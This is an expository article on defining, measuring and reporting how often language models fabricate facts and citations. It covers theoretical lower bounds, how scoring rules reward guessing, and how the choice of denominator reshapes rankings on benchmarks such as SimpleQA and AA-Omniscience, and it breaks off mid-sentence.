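# Measuring and disclosing how often language models fabricate

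## What counts as a fabrication and what the rate divides

Large language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to requests, called prompts. Their replies are fluent and often correct, but some describe books that nobody wrote or findings that no study reported, in the same tone as the rest of the text. This is usually called hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements. Fabrication is a narrower term for specific content that is presented as fact or as coming from a source but has no basis in the world or in that source. A fabrication rate is the number of fabricated items divided by a stated total, such as all claims, all answers or all questions.

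A model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. OpenAI points out that none of this text is labeled true or false. Models spell correctly because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text. A stranger's birthday can't be inferred from such patterns, but even if the training text lacks it, the model can still produce a day and a month, because that is what usually follows "was born on". Later training makes replies more useful and reduces errors, but the model still doesn't look facts up unless the developer has attached a search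 tool or a database.

*GhostCite* (2026) describes the same process for academic references, in which a model combines a likely author for the field, a likely conference and the right technical vocabulary in the rigid format of a reference. The same happens with acronyms. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

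### Four kinds of error under one name

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the term spread to any fluent statement that is factually wrong. The older and newer senses can conflict. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, but a researcher who tests general knowledge might not.

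The clearest case is an invented entity or source. In *HalluLens*, a standard test for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ask models about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, so any specific description of the shop is a fabrication. Researchers agree that such inventions count as fabrications, except in requested fiction, which the taxonomy in *HAD* (2025) explicitly excludes.

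References are harder to classify, because a model can garble a real one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a manual classification of 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 were entirely invented and 27 had only some details corrupted. A rule that counts only wholly invented sources would exclude those 27. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports a related problem called "title drift", in which a model closely paraphrases a real paper's title. The study's matching software required a similarity score above 0.85, which the drifted titles did not reach. With a lower threshold, some of them would presumably have counted as badly cited real papers.

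A false statement about a real thing is harder to classify. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, gives the example of calling Sydney the capital of Australia, where both places exist but the fact is wrong. Marín separates such errors from invented institutions and mechanisms, and notes that some datasets label them all "inaccurate". *HAD* and a survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), call a statement a contradiction if established knowledge refutes it and a fabrication if no known evidence supports it.

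That rule is convenient for graders, but it classifies statements by the available records and ignores how the model produced them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Anyone with the birth certificate could refute all three answers, yet they look made up in a way that "Sydney" does not.

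Variation between attempts is probably the better sign. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation", with fabrication as a synonym, for answers given without enough knowledge. Such answers tend to be arbitrary and to change when someone repeats the question. On that view, the three birthdays are fabrications, while "Sydney" is an ordinary mistake if the model gives it every time. The sign can fail, because a model can repeat the same invention. A test that grades only one answer per question can't measure variation, so its error rate includes ordinary mistakes as well as fabrications.

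Researchers disagree more sharply about outdated answers. A model whose training data end in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, which has been false since the 2024 Paris games. Bang and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, which they define as inconsistency with the training data or the user's input, because the Tokyo answer is consistent with both. OpenAI's definition would include it. The narrower definition is harder to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, and *HalluLens* has to assume that Wikipedia was part of them. A similar dispute arises over bad sources. Google's AI Overview repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers, and *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) treats this as a hallucination. Neither answer is a fabrication, because the first reflects information that was once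 correct and the second repeats a page that exists.

When the user supplies a document, answers about its content are judged against the document rather than the world. *HalluLens* includes a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and a question about where, according to the document, they took place. "Paris" is true but still a hallucination, because the document does not contain it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) states more generally that content can be correct but unsupported by the given text, or supported by the text but wrong about the world. "Paris" is also a fabrication if the model presents it as what the document says, but not if the model openly says the document is mistaken.

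The remaining type is a real source cited for something it does not contain. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI research tools for lawyers, calls this "misgrounded". Its example is a correct statement about the constitutional right to same-sex marriage that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The study counts an answer as hallucinated if it is either false or misgrounded. A correct answer with no citation is only incomplete, since it asserts nothing false.

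Companies selling legal research tools have used "hallucination" more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. An executive at Thomson Reuters appeared to reserve the word for invented cases, statutes and regulations. By either standard, a tool that cited the same real but irrelevant case in every answer would be free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* argues that misgrounded answers, which cite real sources that don't support them, may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to open and read the source to catch them.

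Not every incorrect citation of a real source is a fabrication, however. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort incorrect citations into nine categories. In one, the cited paper contains nothing to support the claim. In another, the citing author stretches a real finding, for instance from Twitter to all social media. The first is fabrication, but the second is misrepresentation because the claim has some basis in the source. Human authors also misquote sources, and a 2015 review of the medical literature, cited in the same paper, estimated a quotation error rate of 25.4%, with major errors at 11.9%.

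### Numerator, denominator and prompts

Belikova and Rykov treat hallucination as a property of a whole configuration (the input, the output, the available evidence and the unit being judged) rather than of a model alone. A fabrication rate also depends on more than the model. Defining one requires a numerator (the number of fabricated items), a denominator (the total used to calculate their share) and the set of prompts that produced the text.

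The fabrication rate depends on the denominator, as an invented example shows. A model gives ten answers, which a checker splits into 70 claims. A claim is one checkable statement taken from a longer answer. Seven claims are fabricated, all of them in two answers. The rate is 10% per claim (7 out of 70) and 20% per answer (2 out of 10), and both rates are correct. The table shows what happens when one feature of the example changes at a time.

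| Case | Fabricated claims / all claims | Replies with a fabrication / all replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7 / 70 = 10% | 2 / 10 = 20% |
| The seven fabrications fall in seven different answers | 7 / 70 = 10% | 7 / 10 = 70% |
| The eight clean answers gain 70 more true claims | 7 / 140 = 5% | 2 / 10 = 20% |
| The model receives ten more prompts and declines them all | 7 / 70 = 10% | 2 / 20 = 10% |

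The per-answer rate is usually closer to the risk for someone who will act on a whole answer, while the per-claim rate indicates how many fabrications someone checking statements one by one can expect to find. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports both, describing the first as frequency and the second as density. Some tests mix the two. *HalluHard* (2026) judges individual claims in law, research and medicine but whole responses in programming, where a single line often makes sense only in context.

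The number of claims depends on how a checker splits the answer. In an example from Liu, Gangal and colleagues, a model states that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. A checker who splits this sentence in two gets a false claim about the prize and a true one about the novels, so half the claims are wrong, and the answer as a whole counts as wrong. Splitting the description of the novels further would lower the rate per claim.

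The numerator depends on how unverifiable claims are classified. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) checked 85,022 claims and classed 5,540 as hallucinated and 2,189 as unverifiable. The hallucination rate is 6.5% of all claims, or 9.1% if the unverifiable ones are counted as hallucinations. Liu, Gangal and colleagues would mark such claims as unknown. *HalluLens* counts them as hallucinations in its short-question test, on the grounds that every question has a findable answer. The legal study that reports frequency and density also publishes "strict" versions of both, which include only claims that the reference answer contradicts.

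Harder or more misleading prompts raise the fabrication rate even when the model stays the same. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* reports a larger share of unsupported claims on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit confident errors, than on the quiz questions of TriviaQA. For easier prompts, on scientific topics with broad consensus, Shao cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were hallucinated. A rate from either kind of test applies to people's real conversations with a deployed product only to the extent that the test prompts resemble them.

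### Abstention

An abstention, a reply in which the model says it does not know or declines to answer, contains no fabrication, so a program that answers "I don't know" to every prompt has a fabrication rate of zero per prompt even though it is useless. A low rate means little unless the reader also knows how often the model answered and how often it was right. Bang and colleagues therefore publish a false refusal rate, the share of questions that a model declines although it should be able to answer them.

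Abstentions also affect the rate, as the last row of the table shows. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models writing code use software packages that do not exist. Refusals, including replies with no usable code, ranged from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini at minimal reasoning effort. A refusal names no packages, so it does not change the share of named packages that are invented, but it lowers the share of replies that contain an invented package. A model may therefore do better on the per-reply measure partly because it writes less code.

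One remedy is to exclude abstentions from the denominator. *KGHaluBench* (2026) does this for one of its rates, as do some tests of short factual questions. The program that never answers then has no rate, since zero divided by zero is undefined. But a model that answers only one easy question in a hundred, and answers it correctly, still has a fabrication rate of zero.

A model may also abstain partially, by leaving out a doubtful date or writing that something is likely. Liu, Gangal and colleagues warn against treating "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true". A checker who removes the hedge will record a confident falsehood that the model never produced.

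Evidence about fabrication rates comes from mathematical theory, controlled tests with and without a supplied document, and experiments that separate retrieval (finding relevant passages) from writing the answer. It also comes from audits of products in use, companies' reports on their own models, and the legal record.

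## What theory says about the lowest possible rate

Mathematicians can derive a minimum fabrication rate without testing any model if they idealise the model and its training data. Most later work builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which concerns base models. These have gone through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into chatbots. If a base model is calibrated, a condition explained below, its hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The hallucination rate here is the share of the model's unprompted factual statements that are false. The idealised training data contain no falsehoods, so every false statement is also a fabrication.

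The result covers only arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which follow no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication year of *The Shining* as another example. Arithmetic is different, because a model that has learned the rules can compare two numbers it has never seen together. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for hallucinations in arithmetic.

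### Calibration and facts seen once

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to statements. They call a model calibrated if the statements it produces with any given probability occur in real text with that same probability, on average. This definition does not depend on how sure the model sounds. It is a weak condition, since a useless model that gave every possible statement the same probability would meet it.

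The proof also needs an estimate of how much is missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised one, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a training set consists of ten posts about what people had for lunch. Two lunches appear in three posts each, and four lunches appear in one post each. The Good-Turing estimate is that 4/10, or 40%, of future posts will describe a lunch that is not in the training set. This is the share of posts that would describe a new lunch if each post were removed in turn and compared with the other nine.

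A calibrated model has to match that share. About 40% of its statements must describe lunches absent from its training data, and it has no means of telling which of those lunches really happened. Possible lunches vastly outnumber real ones, so nearly all of these statements are false. In its simplest form, which holds with 99% probability, the bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

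Here n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact, and miscalibration ranges from 0 to 1. Ten posts are far too few for the formula to guarantee anything. With a million posts in the same proportions, the last term is 0.007 and the term before it is negligible. The floor is then 39.3% for a perfectly calibrated model and 29.3% for one with a miscalibration of 0.1. If miscalibration is 0.4 or more, the formula no longer gives a floor above zero.

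The formula assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Real life is less random, since some people, for example, eat the same lunch every day. Kalai and Vempala accept that a model could learn such habits and hallucinate less. They also show that nobody can prove a much higher minimum rate in general. They construct an artificial model that usually repeats known facts but sometimes, at the Good-Turing rate, picks unseen statements at random. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate does not exceed the share of facts seen once.

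A low theoretical minimum does not imply a low actual rate, as invented references show. Researchers publicise their papers, so most titles appear many times, in journals, in indexes and on personal web pages. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect few references to appear only once, and they see no statistical reason why models must invent them. Models have done so anyway, perhaps because a network of limited size can't store every title accurately.

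### From judging text to writing it

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". They used a reduction, showing that generating valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a text is valid. A language model can be used to judge a text by checking the probability the model assigns to it. If this test classifies texts poorly, the model must also generate errors.

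The argument starts by dividing all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Half of the items in a test are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training source, and half are errors picked at random. The model counts as accepting a text if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of items misjudged is err_IIV, for "is it valid". For any base model,

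err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is the share of the model's output that consists of errors. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration, equal to the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Each error that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but more than 1/|E| of the model's output, at least twice as much. The model can also wrongly reject valid text, and because valid text is half of the test, the rejected share of real text is twice its share of the test. If δ is small, about the same share of the model's output lies below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of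 the output below it consists of errors.

A model whose training data lacks one person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 is just below it. The model correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the right one, which makes up half of the test, so err_IIV is 0.5. Nothing lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365.

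Now suppose the model always replies "I don't know", although the training source always gives a date. It still rejects the right date, so err_IIV stays at 0.5. But all of its output lies above the threshold and no real text does, so δ is 1 and the floor falls below zero. The model avoids all errors by giving a reply that its training text never contains.

For birthdays in general, Kalai and colleagues recover the earlier result. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions, provided the questions are as varied as those in the data. With 100 million training examples, the full theorem subtracts 0.5 percentage points for lucky guesses and 1.5 for sampling error, which leaves a floor of 18.0% minus any miscalibration. Removing errors from the training data and adding examples of "I don't know"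 would not eliminate this floor.

### How scoring rewards guesses

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore never lowers a model's expected score, however unsure the model is. They examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

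They propose choosing a confidence threshold t, deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and stating this rule in the question. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2), so the 20% guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average.

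| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a 20% guess | Average score of an 80% guess | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The journal version of 2026 adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues gave each model 4,326 short factual questions and tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's score under ordinary scoring. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models also improved. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without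 the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

The experiment is good evidence that scoring can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but weaker evidence that scoring explains why deployed models still fabricate, because no model was trained under the new rules. Developers can also accept a lower accuracy score, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini. On the same questions, it answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly and abstained on the rest, while the earlier o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly.

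### The dispute over inevitability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) conclude in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They treat a language model as any computer program that takes in text and always returns text. Their proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonalisation technique. They number all the models, including every stage of their training, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. Model 5, for example, is wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

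The proof is valid, but it defines "hallucination" very broadly. Each question has exactly one correct output, and any other output counts as a hallucination, including an arithmetic error or "I don't know" when the defined answer is something else. The theorem therefore shows that no program can answer every question correctly, but it doesn't show that every program must invent facts.

The most direct reply to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable is that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates in the ordinary sense, though it would by Xu and colleagues' definition. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim, and in the 2025 preprint they argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

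*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) presents a theorem about abstention on yes-or-no questions in formal mathematics. In a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, no program can answer yes to every statement that the theory proves and no to every statement that it refutes. A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some questions that have a settled answer. This limit does not apply to arithmetic with addition alone, for which a procedure exists that answers every question correctly. Imamura adds that the theorem gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

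Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that every model fails on infinitely many inputs but deny that this matters in practice. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability, as with questions longer than a million words, which hardly anyone asks. They prove that, with good enough training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be brought arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that frequent hallucinations in real products must come from the data or the algorithm. This answers Xu and colleagues well, but the Good-Turing floor still applies because it concerns facts missing from the data a developer actually has.

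Looking facts up reduces the number of facts a model lacks. Kalai and Vempala note that even a database built only from the training data could help, since it stores titles more reliably than a network does. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes Xu and colleagues' theorem as a reason to rely on retrieval and human checks, because a model can't remove all of its own errors. The diagonal argument still applies to a model joined to a fixed database, because the combination is also a program. The more practical limit is that when a search fails, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing.

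Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model can't escape the floor simply by being badly calibrated. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, any innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. For example, if one unseen statement in a thousand is true and the model can't tell which, about 99.9% of its new statements will be false on average. More training data alone does not solve this while the model keeps producing new statements. To escape, a model would have to repeat only what it has seen, which would make it a poor writer.

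That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for new sums, paraphrases or inferences from known facts, because a model can get these right without having seen them. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that their framework has no notion of meaning and treats a statement as a fact if it can occur in the source. Innovation in their sense therefore makes fabrication likely only for arbitrary facts.

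### From the floor to a product's rate

Theory can set a lower bound on how often calibrated base models fabricate arbitrary facts, but that bound is hard to calculate for a real model. This requires counting the facts that appear only once in the training data, which is enormous and usually private, and where the same fact can be worded in many ways. Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring calibration over facts rather than words may be computationally infeasible.

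Experiments support the general relationship but not a fixed formula. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination varies with miscalibration and the share of facts seen once. When they treated the bound as an equation and estimated each factor's contribution, the results varied widely with the type and size of model and with the data, so they rely only on the qualitative relationship.

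Deployed products also differ from models that have only been pretrained. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because a model that gave too much or too little probability to the texts above the threshold could improve its predictions by correcting this. Later training has other goals. OpenAI's tests found GPT-4 well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards, although the tests used multiple-choice questions rather than free text. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum fabrication rate for a model that is no longer calibrated, and the model's rate can be above or below the minimum that applied before.

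Instructions alone can change a model's error rate substantially. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that wrong answers carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% of questions and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

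## Short factual questions answered from memory

In the simplest controlled test, called a closed-book test, researchers give a model a factual question without documents or a search tool and compare its reply with a known answer. One such question is which county contained the farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, which the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963. The answer is Faulkner County, so "Polk County" would be wrong, while a model that says it doesn't know has abstained.

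Each question has one short, undisputed answer, so basic marking needs only three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Another language model usually assigns the grades, because a test can contain thousands of questions. The incorrect grade covers ordinary mistakes as well as fabrications.

### Writing and marking the questions

People wrote the questions for SimpleQA, a 2024 test of this kind, but handwritten tests are slow to extend to new subjects. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had GPT-5 write the questions for *AA-Omniscience*. GPT-5 took facts from official documentation and other authoritative sources, turned them into questions, and revised or discarded the poor ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" was too vague, so GPT-5 specified a Privy Council case from 2020. It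 discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified because the question didn't test knowledge of programming.

Jackson and colleagues also wanted questions that only an expert could answer. They tested the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Together these domains account for 44% of US wages.

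The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models and 600 that it had already published. It also added new questions and fixed ambiguous ones. Scores on v1.1 are therefore not comparable with scores on the original set.

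In the 2025 paper, the instructions tell the model to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade, "partially correct", to the usual three. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model says it would need to check a table, the grade is "not attempted".

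Some grades are less obvious. The grader's instructions count "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is version "1.5.0" of a software library. They count a reply as not attempted when the model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment about fake barns, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, even though Ginet is the right answer. The number of incorrect answers therefore includes some that are merely imprecise and excludes some tentative guesses.

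The main score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index and now calls the net score, is

net score = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

The AA-Omniscience score runs from −100 to 100. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 15, scores 35. The one-point deduction for each incorrect answer matches the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 0.5, but the AA-Omniscience instructions don't include the size of the penalty.

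A program that never answers scores 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for each wrong answer instead of a full point. A model that answers everything and is right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0, putting it ahead of the program that never answers. They consider the problem mostly theoretical, since every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

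### Three rates from the same answers

There are at least three ways to turn the grades into a rate. The number of wrong answers can be divided by all questions, by the questions the model attempted, or by the questions it did not answer correctly, which include wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis uses the third method and calls the result the hallucination rate. SimpleQA's usual measure is the share of attempted answers that are correct, so its counterpart is the second rate, the share of attempts that are wrong.

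OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports accuracy and hallucination rates on SimpleQA for seven models without web access, but doesn't define the denominator of the hallucination rate. The two rates don't add up to more than 100% for any model, which is consistent with both being shares of all questions. If they are, the other two rates can be calculated from OpenAI's rounded figures.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of misses |
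|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 46% | 100% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 54% | 93% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 74% | 35% |

Whether gpt-5-thinking or the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini fabricates less depends on the denominator. The smaller model gives wrong answers to 26% of all questions, against 40% for the larger one, because it attempts only about half of them. Among attempted questions, the smaller model is wrong more often, at 54% against 42%. Among questions each model did not answer correctly, the smaller model gave a wrong answer 33% of the time and the larger one 89%.

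Other models' rankings also depend on which rate is used. OpenAI's older o3 has the second-lowest rate per attempt but the highest rate per miss, because it attempted nearly every question, so nearly every miss was a wrong answer. GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking-mini have the same rate per attempt, but GPT-4o gave wrong answers to twice as many questions.

Each of the three denominators is useful for a different purpose. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the rate per attempt. The rate per question is better for estimating how many wrong answers a batch of similar questions will produce. The rate per miss shows what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer, which is useful to a developer who wants it to abstain more, but it is a poor guide to how often a user will receive a wrong answer.

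### High accuracy with a high rate

A very accurate model can have a high rate per miss because its few misses are on the questions that are hardest for it. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 75% confidence in its answer to each of 100 questions, so its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. If it answers every question, it gets about 75 right and 25 wrong, for a net score (right minus wrong) of about 50, compared with 0 if it had abstained throughout. But its rate per miss is 100%, because every miss is a wrong answer rather than an abstention.

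On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had answered 67.2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions correctly, the highest accuracy the company had measured. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions, and its hallucination rate was 72.6% of misses. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. Of all questions, Fable 5.1 answered about 23.8% wrongly and Fable 5 about 22.0%. The newer model's shares of right and wrong answers were thus each 1.8 percentage points higher, and the two models tied on the index. The hallucination rate rose by nine points, much more than the share of wrong answers, partly because Fable 5.1 had fewer misses.

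A model's score on the AA-Omniscience index can rise along with its hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 on the index, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Opus 5 answered more often when unsure, and enough of the extra answers were right to outweigh the wrong ones.

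A model can have a low hallucination rate per miss while knowing very little. In the 2025 paper, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with public weights, larger ones knew more facts but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Knowing facts and recognising what one doesn't know appear to be partly separate abilities, and a single rate can't describe both.

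The leaders on each measure in late 2026 show the same split. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page and the December figures from the page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The two rows use different questions, so the rise between them does not measure progress.

| Test and date | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate (wrong, of misses) |
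|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| v1.1, early December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% |

MiniCPM5-1B is a tiny model, and its rate of 1% means that it hardly ever answered when it didn't know the right answer. Gemini 4 Carbon is more interesting because it is among the strongest models overall. Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply that it was wrong on about 12% of all questions, or roughly 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on fewer than 4% of all questions at the setting with the lowest rate. It must also have known fewer answers than Fable 5.2, because with so few errors its net score would otherwise have been at least as high. A buyer who fears wrong answers much more than missing ones might reasonably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

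The highest accuracy on the original question set was 39% at its launch in November 2025. Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 at 57% the following April, and Fable 5.1 reached 67% in September. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes Gemini 3 Pro's early lead on the index, 13 points against 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus, mainly to accuracy. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same main reason for Claude Fable 5's seven-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Until recently, then, the leading models scored better mostly by knowing more answers. The low rates of the Gemini 4 models may reflect a change of emphasis.

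### Subject, language and rarity

A model that is reliable in one subject may not be reliable in another. In the 2025 paper, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

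These results compare models within a subject, but they can't show whether models in general fabricate more about law than about health. Artificial Analysis rescales the published scores within each subject, from the worst model to the best, and even the unscaled scores would depend on how hard each subject's questions were. Jackson and colleagues consider the published sample of 600 of the original questions too small for reliable results by subject.

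AA-Omniscience is entirely in English, and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. *Beware AI's Tall Tales* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, University of Hong Kong) tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese. It distinguished factual hallucinations, which contradict reality, from "faithful" ones, which depart from the context given to the model. Most models were better at controlling faithful hallucinations than factual ones. GPT-5's Thinking and Auto modes took the top two places, with the Claude 4 Opus models close behind. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro models did best among the Chinese models but were well behind the leaders.

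So the Chinese models did not gain an overall lead from working in Chinese. Testing whether a given model fabricates more in Chinese than in English would require asking it the same questions in both languages.

If the theory is right, a fact's rarity should matter more than its subject or language. *KGHaluBench* tries to account for this. Its questions come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities such as people, companies and paintings. The software picks an entity at random, favoring less common types, and then picks three facts about it. In a typical question, the model must write a 200-word overview of the actor Robin Williams that includes his occupation, birthplace and children. The answer is longer than in SimpleQA, but each of the three facts can be checked against the database.

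A random draw may produce mostly famous people for one model and mostly obscure albums for another. *KGHaluBench* corrects for this by estimating how difficult each question is:

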